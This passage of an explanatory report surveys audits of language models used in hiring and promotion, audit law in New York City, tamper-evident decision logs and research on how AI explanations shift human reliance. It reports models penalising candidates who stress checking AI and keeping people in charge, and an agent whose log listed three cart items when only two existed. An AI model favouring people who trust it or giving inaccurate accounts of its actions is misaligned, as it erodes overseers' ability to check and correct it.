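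The researchers also compared ten of these models with their base versions, which were trained only to predict text. The table shows how much alignment, the further training that adapts a model to human instructions and preferences, enlarged each difference. The table also compares the models with human employers in earlier experiments, using a slightly different average across models.

| Candidates | Human employers | Aligned models | Change in the difference due to alignment |
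|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more | +396% |
| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more | +413% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer | +152% |

Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline. The aligned models amplified all three differences compared with their base versions. Compared with human employers, they amplified only the advantage for women, while reversing the racial difference and greatly reducing the penalty for disability.

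The large percentages partly reflect small starting points. In the ten matched pairs, an increase of 396% corresponds to a rise in women's advantage from about 2.6% to 13.5%. The base models also gave qualifications almost no weight, and alignment increased that weight by 235–352%. Relative to the effect of qualifications, the effects of sex and race therefore grew only a little, and the effect of disability shrank. This suggests that alignment made the models more responsive to almost everything in a profile, though it does not help a disabled candidate who loses to someone equally qualified.

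Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open data. In the safety data, examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This shortage may plausibly explain the penalty, but the evidence comes from only one model family. Retraining a model with more examples about disability would be a better test.

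### Bias from the wording of files and rationales

Keita and colleagues tested whether a candidate's presentation affects a model's salary estimate and the words in its rationale. They started with 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions kept the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men.

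Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

To separate the effect of the name from that of the description, the researchers swapped the two on 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models. Words associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.0–2.9%. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, by 1.2–2.0%. An employer that removed names would therefore leave much of the gap in place.

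The same thing could happen with appraisals. If supervisors call men "decisive" and equally effective women "empathetic", a model that uses the appraisals may rate the men higher even if it has no data on anyone's sex. Old appraisals can influence new decisions this way even if every statement in them is true.

Adjectives suggesting warmth also made up a larger share of all adjectives in the women's rationales than in the men's, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, while the share suggesting agency, such as "strong", was 0.33 to 2.09 points higher in the men's. Most of these differences came from repeating words already in the résumés. When the description was the same, the candidate's name and pronouns rarely had a detectable effect on these adjectives.

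The models therefore mostly passed on gendered language instead of inventing it, so a grounding check would not catch it. The experiment does not show whether the kind of rationale a manager reads would change the manager's choice. The models tested were relatively old or small, and included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

### Why audits disagree

Some audits measure models' opinions instead of their decisions. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on statements about work in twelve languages. It also reversed each statement to check that the models were not simply agreeing with everything. All ten favoured female managers over male ones and older workers over younger ones.

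The main results do not agree on which group benefits:

| Audit | What the models did | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Matched résumés to jobs | Women's names favoured in 11.1% of cases | White candidates favoured over Black ones |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chose whom to interview | Women favoured | Black candidates favoured over white ones |
| Wang and colleagues | Made hiring decisions | Women favoured | Black candidates favoured over white ones |
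| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Men favoured | Varied by model |
| Tan and colleagues | Scored and compared anonymised résumés | Men favoured in scoring, mixed results in comparisons | Chinese and white candidates favoured over Malay and Indian ones |
| Guey and colleagues | Responded to opinions | Female managers favoured | Not tested |

One reason is the type of model. An embedding model measures similarity between texts and is usually not trained to treat people fairly, whereas alignment changes how a chatbot responds to sex and race. Newer models may also have been trained differently from older ones, so a result from 2024 may no longer hold.

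A model's bias can also vary by task. The same model could favour women when selecting candidates for interview but give lower salary estimates for them. If a firm relied on it for both tasks, the two biases would not cancel out, because a woman who got the job would still be paid less than a man with the same record.

Changing the prompt can change the results even when the model and task stay the same. Karvonen and Marks found little bias until they added realistic details about the employer. Keita and colleagues cite another study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt. The audits also signal identity differently, with some stating a candidate's race and others relying on a name or a hobby. Because the studies differ in several of these ways at once, nobody can tell how much each difference contributes to the results.

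An employer therefore cannot assume that a published result applies to its own system. Even a system that shows no bias on one task may show it on another. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) studied three small models and found an internal signal related to how expert a person seemed. This signal could vary with a person's race or gender even when the difficulty of the language in the model's answers barely changed. When the researchers weakened the signal in one model, the share of candidates it would hire fell from 78.4% to 52.7%. A difference in the signal could therefore affect hiring decisions even if it had no visible effect in another test.

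### Favouritism outside the protected groups

Discrimination laws cover characteristics such as race and sex, but a model can also favour candidates for reasons those laws don't cover. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang studied whether models prefer their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write their own versions and then judge the results.

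In the study, which controlled for quality, models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones, with self-preference rates from 68% to 92%. They also preferred their own versions to those by other models. Simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than 60%.

This could affect promotions too. If A's manager drafts appraisals with the same model that later ranks the candidates, and the runner-up's manager writes them without it, A could gain an advantage from a choice that neither employee made. Comparing results for men and women would not reveal this advantage unless one group's managers used the model more often.

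Attitudes towards AI can have a similar effect. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of the introductions to 566 résumés. One version expressed trust in AI, another described using it pragmatically, and a third did not mention it. The fourth was sceptical and emphasised checking AI output and keeping people in charge of decisions. Seven models compared pairs of versions of the same résumé.

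All seven models preferred each of the other three versions to the sceptical one, but the size of the preference varied widely. The sceptical version lost to the one that did not mention AI by a net 6% of comparisons with Claude 3 Haiku and 62% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Expressing trust helped less reliably. Five models preferred the trusting version to the pragmatic one, but Gemini 3 Flash strongly preferred the pragmatic one.

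The candidates in these comparisons were otherwise identical. When the researchers compared different people, qualifications mattered more than attitude. Even so, an employer using such a model could gradually select against the people most likely to check its recommendations.

Mao and colleagues also simulated company boards with GPT-4o. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards. This result is weak evidence about real directors, because the instructions told the simulated ones how to think about AI. The researchers reduced the bias in résumé screening with a prompt that separated a candidate's merit from their attitude to AI, which worked better than standard warnings about bias.

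### Whether anonymous files or written reasons help

Tan and colleagues tested whether removing names prevents bias, using 100 invented résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. For example, one version mentioned Mandarin and a chess club, while another might mention Malay and volunteering at a mosque.

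The models the researchers tested could identify ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but could identify gender only after the researchers added activities, volunteering and hobbies. People who saw all the details did about as well as the models.

The details also affected decisions. Across 18 models, résumés associated with Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates usually ranked lowest. Some of the details may have been relevant to the job, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. But none of the jobs required a particular language, and when the researchers varied only the languages, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

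The researchers used deliberately stereotypical details, so the effects may be smaller with ordinary résumés.

Requiring a rationale did not help either. Tan and colleagues ran every test twice, once asking only for a decision or score and once asking for two or three sentences of explanation first. They measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages across the 18 models were:

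| Test | No rationale | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two résumés | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Scoring résumés for a shortlist | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The gap was slightly larger with a rationale in both tests, but it shrank for some models and grew for others. None of the statistical tests showed a consistent direction. The results therefore do not establish that rationales increase bias, but they also give employers no reason to expect that rationales will reduce it.

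The researchers also reported a second measure, which compared the results with those of an ideal evaluator that ignored the added details. Scores on this measure were also slightly worse with a rationale. They are harder to interpret as bias, because the original résumés had no section on languages or interests, so a model that preferred longer or fuller résumés would score badly even if it treated every group the same.

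These results apply to models that explain a decision before making it, unlike the Sofia design, where the ranking comes first.

Telling a model to act fairly is also unreliable. Keita and colleagues had models play a senior HR expert who had received fairness training and used standard methods to assess pay. Compared with the ordinary recruiter role, this role significantly narrowed the salary gap in seven of fifteen comparisons, widened it in two and made no clear difference in the other six. When the models considered the whole profile, as they would in practice, only GPT-3.5 showed a significant change, and its gap narrowed by just $321.

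Karvonen and Marks reduced bias more by editing the model's internals than by giving it instructions. An employer that cannot edit its model can compare models before buying one, test the model on matched versions of its own files, and then monitor selection rates for each job.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires some employers to commission audits of this kind for automated tools used to hire or promote people. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an independent auditor must examine the tool every year and calculate adverse impact ratios, and the employer must publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, what the tool evaluates and how to request an alternative.

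The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, but notes that the audits measure only one kind of bias and cover only race and gender.

Many employers may fall outside New York City's AI bias audit law. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law*, it applies only when an AI tool plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer whose managers play that role does not have to commission an audit, so human approval can help an employer avoid an outside check for bias.

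Published audits are rare. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website. Among 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not apply to them, but an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

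Most of the published audits showed ratios above the four-fifths threshold. These audits may not be typical, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law does not cover it.

The city's enforcement agency has had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a statement by the Comptroller reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

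The agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

Better enforcement would not fix the way the audits calculate bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge it all. A vendor like pymetrics could then report a lowest ratio of 0.90 for race even if one job in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The audits also do not cover disability, so they would miss the one group that the aligned models in Wang and colleagues' study selected less often.

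## Records of how a decision was made

An audit can reveal unequal selection rates for a job, but an employer needs a provenance record to trace how an individual decision was made. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that many organisations keep this information scattered across emails, tickets and configuration files, which makes events hard to reconstruct after a complaint.

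### What to record

This invented record covers Employee A's promotion, in the version of the case where a decision core ranks the candidates and a language model only writes the rationale:

| What to record | Entry for Employee A |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 30 months in post and an average rating of 4.2, read from the personnel database on 2 March, with the same data for the runner-up |
| Decision core | Ranking formula, version 8: A first, runner-up second |
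| Retrieved passages | Promotion policy, version 5, and A's last two appraisals |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, settings and prompt, version 12 |
| Raw output | Full text of the rationale, including "A led a migration project" |
| Evidence check | Months and rating supported, no record of the project |
| Rule result | Pass |
| What the reviewer saw | The ranking and rationale, with the warning about the project behind a link |
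| Reviewer's activity | Case open for 50 seconds, no links opened |
| Decision | Approved by the head of department on 3 March |
| Reason | "Meets the criteria and led the migration project" |

The software found the problem with the project, but the warning was behind a link that the manager never opened, and the manager then cited the project as a reason for the promotion. If the record contained only "rule check passed, promotion approved", an investigator would learn none of this.

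The record should also identify the version of the policy that applied in March. Otherwise, if the firm raises its threshold from 24 to 36 months in June, an investigator in July could mistake A's promotion for a breach. The record should mark the rationale as machine-written, as Atlassian's sales system does with its entries, so that it is not later retrieved as evidence of A's achievements.

Employers cannot yet rely on a settled international format for AI system logs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes what these logs should be able to do, but it was still a final draft in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

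### How a log can reveal tampering

After a complaint, someone might want to change the manager's 50 seconds to ten minutes. Ojewale and colleagues make such edits detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. Each log entry includes the code of the entry before it:

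hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

H is the hash function, usually one called SHA-256. The log for A might look like this, with invented and shortened codes:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ranked first | start | 7c1 |
| 2 | Case open for 50 seconds | 7c1 | e94 |
| 3 | Promotion approved | e94 | 2ab |

1. Someone changes "50 seconds" to "ten minutes" in entry 2.
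2. A checking program recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets b05 instead of e94, so it reports a mismatch.
3. The person replaces e94 with b05 in entry 2 to hide the change.
4. Entry 3 still contains e94 as its previous hash, so the program now reports a mismatch there.

To hide the edit completely, the person would have to recalculate every later entry. An administrator with full control of the log could do this quickly. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a security design for AI agents, therefore lets the operator store the latest hash in an outside system where nobody can change it. If someone rewrites the log or deletes its newest entries, its latest hash will no longer match the outside copy. Without that copy, the shorter chain left by a deletion would look valid.

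*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when the organisation running a system also keeps its log, people still have to trust that organisation. An employee in a dispute with their employer has good reason to want a copy of the log held by someone outside the organisation.

Even a perfect chain does not prove that an entry was true when the system or the manager wrote it. If someone enters the wrong start date for A, the chain preserves the mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that ordered food for a participant logged three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. A log can also leave things out, such as a manager's private conversation with ChatGPT about the candidates.

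### Why a rerun cannot replace the stored output

A software vendor might offer to rerun the model on the same file instead of storing what it produced. An investigation published in July 2026 shows the problem with this. Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. As Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains, two staff members each sent identical CVs to ten identical job listings. They also gave the same scripted answers in repeated video interviews with Talenteria's AI interviewer. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports these ranges:

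| Identical material | Platform | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV for a legal job | Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| CV for a technical job | Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Interview answers for the legal job | Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |
| ChatGPT-written CV for the technical job | Manatal | 55% | 78% |

With a pass mark of 6, the same legal CV could lead to an interview or a rejection. The written summaries also varied between identical candidates, so a rerun might not reproduce the reasons a recruiter originally read.

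An employer needs to log the action taken on each candidate as well as the score, because software can treat candidates with the same score differently. When Privacy International set the pass mark to 6, Talenteria's software moved two technical candidates with scores of 2.83 to the reject folder but did not reject others with the same score.

The test used only two people's CVs, so it cannot show how often real applicants face such differences. Talenteria (2026) replied that it could not comment conclusively on the results without the test data and configuration. It had also replaced its GPT-4 generation models with GPT-5 models, and it releases a new version about once a month. An employer that stored only the final decision would have the same difficulty explaining it a few months later.

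Language models usually choose each word with some randomness. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the most likely word, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that commercial services can still give different answers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero in the lab's test produced 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 words or parts of words before they began to diverge. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on demand, and the batch size slightly alters how the calculations round. This can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.

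An employer running its own model can use software that avoids this, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of about 34%. Exact repetition also requires the same hardware and software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the details to record, including the model revision, numerical precision and batch settings. An employer using a commercial service may not know all of these, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change the model behind a name without notice.

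*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids much of the problem by storing the model's output and rerunning only the ordinary software around the model. In A's case, an investigator could recalculate the ranking and the rule check from the stored inputs, then read the original rationale. Rerunning the model can still help show how much the result depended on chance. If a candidate scored 5.5 and twenty reruns gave scores from 5.4 to 7.3, the stored score would explain the rejection, and the reruns would show that the candidate could easily have been accepted.

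### Finding affected decisions and comparing reviewers

If the firm discovers that it imported one department's ratings incorrectly, it can search its records for every promotion that used them. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a similar error. Its software gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, but faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones to identify the affected cases, including those where the error changed whether staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call. Without the original scores, the researchers could not have known what staff were responding to.

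Records also let an employer compare how often reviewers override the system, though a difference based on few cases may be due to chance. Suppose one manager overrides 1 recommendation in 40 and another overrides 6 in 40. If both were equally likely to override, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The managers may also have reviewed different kinds of cases.

Records can show a clear pattern without showing its cause. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied about 1,500 kinds of pop-up warning at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one warning, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical team found no fault in the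 software, and only interviews with staff revealed likely causes, including the recent end of universal masking.

Finally, records can help an employee challenge a particular claim. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which presents Kerry Thornhill's comment on draft rules in Colorado, describes an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" and so has nothing to investigate. An applicant told that the reason was four recorded months of experience against a requirement of twelve can dispute the four months or how the employer applied the requirement. Thornhill also asks for records, made at the time, of what the human reviewer considered. In the promotion case, the runner-up could challenge the migration project only if the firm disclosed part of A's file.

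### How traces affect the overseer

Information about how a system reached its answer can also influence a reviewer before the decision is final. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of procedural traces, which are written accounts of the steps behind an answer. The experiment used five language models, rather than people, as overseers.

In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's criteria or broke exactly one. The overseer saw customer reviews, always including one that revealed any violation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied the trace and whether each review had a label naming its restaurant. Without labels, the average results were:

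| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% |
| Check of each criterion | 100% | 60% |
| The same, plus a claim to have double-checked a key criterion | 100% | 60% |

The traces barely helped the overseers detect errors, because they already caught almost all of them without traces. The traces mainly made the overseers less willing to approve anything. The researchers calculated that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a detailed trace would prevent about 7 missed errors and cause about 105 more rejections of correct work. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

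Longer traces increased wrongful rejections most in Qwen3-Next 80B, which rejected 58% of correct recommendations when given no trace and 96% when given the longest one. Two Claude Opus models showed no clear change. Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced Qwen's 96% to 65%, so a personnel system should label each passage with the employee it describes. But even with the restaurant names added, wrongful rejections still rose with longer traces in the three susceptible models.

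The traces were also template text, not real logs, and the evidence of an error was always visible, so the experiment cannot show whether a convincing trace would hide a subtler error or how a manager would react.

Small studies with people give mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary step-by-step display, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass were wrong. A redesigned display in the last study helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error while using it were more confident that the agent was right.

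*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that 20 people located errors in a coding agent's work faster and more accurately with a redesigned display than with ordinary logs. But they were answering multiple-choice questions about specific logs, so they knew what to look for. A manager approving a promotion may not suspect an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

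### Privacy, retention and unread logs

A detailed record of A's promotion contains personal information about A and the runner-up. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with links to fuller records that fewer people can open. They also want a log of who reads the records.

Employers have to decide how long to keep the full text. Some laws set minimum periods, but keeping the text longer exposes more personal data to leaks and misuse. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and erases them after a set time, while keeping the hashes and the outcome. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can reconstruct the erased reasoning.

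The record is also a way of monitoring the manager, since it includes how long the case was open and which links the manager opened. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers. Using this data to judge managers could also make it less informative, because a manager can leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it.

Written reasons can become just as uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the warnings, and the menu reason they chose most often was "physician approved override", which explains very little. They typed their own comments for fewer than 0.5% of the warnings, and nonsense such as "Gjgfh" made up 68% of those comments.

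Comments can still be valuable if someone reads them. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, researchers at the American hospital group Partners HealthCare learned of five faulty warnings when a student happened to read what staff had typed while overriding them. *Cranky comments* describes a systematic review of such comments that found faults in 26% of all active rules.

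This is some of the best evidence that records can lead to improvements, but it comes from hospital software, and the benefit depended on people reading the comments. There is much less evidence on personnel decisions. *AuditWeave* (2026), another design for provenance records, reports tests of how fast the log runs and how well it detects tampering, but not of whether people made better decisions. Ojewale and colleagues showed that their design can work in software, and they call for field experiments on whether having records available changes behaviour. An employer could run one by telling a random half of its managers that someone will review their recorded reasons, then comparing how many unsupported claims each half approves.

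## How written explanations change reliance on AI

In the invented log, the head of department spent 50 seconds on Employee A's case, then cited the migration project as a reason for the promotion. The log doesn't show whether the head would have approved the promotion after seeing only the ranking. Researchers study such questions by giving some people only a recommendation and others the same recommendation with an explanation. In several of these experiments, explanations made people follow the system more often without making their decisions more accurate.

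### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what the person does with its advice. A manager who distrusts a ranking may still follow it to save time, so a questionnaire cannot replace a record of decisions. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the system's right recommendations and rejects its wrong ones. Automation dependence is a lasting habit, so a twenty-minute experiment cannot measure it.

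More agreement with a system can be good or bad. In this invented example, a manager makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets a recommendation for each:

| Situation | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions if 50 recommendations are right | Correct decisions if 80 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 70% | 50% | 60 | 66 |
| Explanation that raises all agreement | 80% | 60% | 60 | 72 |
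| Explanation that helps the manager spot errors | 80% | 40% | 70 | 76 |
| Manager always follows the system | 100% | 100% | 50 | 80 |

In the second row, agreement rises by 10 percentage points whether the system is right or wrong. If half the recommendations are right, the gains and losses cancel out. If 80 of 100 are right, the manager makes six more correct decisions but is no better at telling good advice from bad. The improvement comes from copying a fairly accurate system more closely, and a manager who always copied it would do even better. But the manager now catches only 8 of the system's 20 errors instead of 10, which matters to an employer that uses human approval as a safeguard.

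For yes-or-no decisions in general:

change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *a* is the increase in agreement with right recommendations, and *b* is the increase in agreement with wrong ones. If an experiment reports only overall agreement, readers can't tell whether people's judgement improved.

### Screening proposals with and without a rationale

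The experiment closest to a promotion decision took place at MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 real proposals from a 2024 competition on health equity. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve. The other 156 were community screeners. Everyone used the same standard list of criteria, some factual and some requiring personal judgement, to decide whether a proposal was good enough for the next stage.

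GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers compared screening without AI, with the recommendation alone, and with the recommendation plus a written rationale, which they call a narrative. They randomly assigned each screener to two of these conditions and collected 3,002 decisions. Nobody could know which ventures would succeed, so the researchers judged the decisions against a separate expert panel's ratings.

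Accounts of the results differ on whether AI recommendations with written reasons improve decisions. The 2025 conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that people made better decisions with either form of AI help than without AI, and that rationales brought no further improvement. The 2026 version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports an improvement only from recommendations without reasons: "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not".

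Both versions cover 228 evaluators, so the change probably comes from a different analysis rather than new data. In both, adding a rationale did not help. They differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale was still better than no AI, so that result is less certain. Even the 2026 wording does not mean that rationales made decisions worse than they would have been without AI.

The rationales seemed to change which recommendations people followed. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology vendor's account of the 2026 version, screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, whether or not they were given rationales. The decisions of screeners who worked without AI matched the recommendations 54% of the time. But when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal, screeners were more likely to follow it if they had read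 a rationale. Screeners who read rationales let fewer weak proposals through, but they also rejected more proposals that the expert panel wanted to advance.

Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for these wrongful rejections in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast interview *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a good proposal, screeners overrode it about 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% if they also saw a rationale. The conference abstract is more cautious, describing the evidence only as "concerning" and limiting it to unconventional proposals with high potential.

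Okoone explains the result by noting that people tend to give negative information more weight and that rejecting a proposal avoids committing any money. A rationale also gives the screener a ready-made justification. Almost any early proposal has real weaknesses, so a rejection could be a mistake even if every criticism in the rationale is true. The same goes for promotions, where a firm never finds out how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

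In the early account, screeners followed recommendations based on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when the recommendations came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference for recommendations based on objective criteria. Experts and other screeners responded similarly.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more while considering a recommended rejection based on objective criteria were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Closer reading may have led them to find errors, but people who already doubted the recommendation may also have read it more closely.

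### Experiments with online volunteers

A more tightly controlled experiment also found more reliance and no gain in accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67–76% of the time.

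One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage reading. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than those who saw predictions alone. The increase for persuasive explanations was not quite statistically significant, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. An employer therefore cannot prevent extra reliance by telling the model to write neutrally.

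In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. This would explain why more people followed a fairly accurate system without becoming more accurate. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% for the two persuasive styles, although chance could explain the difference.

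The volunteers got immediate feedback, which gave them a chance to learn when to distrust the system. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a promotion worked, and gets no such feedback about the people passed over.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a system's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's estimate of its chance of being right. However, the differences between the four kinds of support in the study narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). In August 2026 the researchers replaced the paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", with a more neutral one and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

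Explanations can also make people reject more advice without improving their judgement. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI system read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The explanations highlighted either job-related words, such as "research", or gendered words, such as "she". People overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw the gendered words, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

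### Whether expertise protects people

The experts at MIT Solve were as easily swayed as the other screeners, but doctors may be harder to mislead. In a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians used AI to help diagnose skin conditions from images. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the AI's diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one.

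Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This finding is a reason to worry about phrases such as "strong leadership potential" in a promotion rationale, because they are hard to contradict.

The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did help them match their confidence more closely to their accuracy. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that people relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

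Partial medical training may not be enough to protect people from misleading explanations when the AI is wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The gain on right advice contributed about 4.6 points to overall accuracy (0.73 × 6.3). Explanations would therefore lower overall accuracy only if they reduced it by more than about 17 points when the AI was wrong (4.6 ÷ 0.27). With an AI that was right half the time, a loss of 6.3 points would cancel the gain.

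The difference between the physicians and the MIT Solve experts may come from the task. A physician can check the image for a feature that the explanation mentions. An expert has no similar way to check a claim that a proposal lacks originality. Promotion decisions involve both kinds of claim, since a manager can look up A's 30 months in post but has to judge A's leadership.

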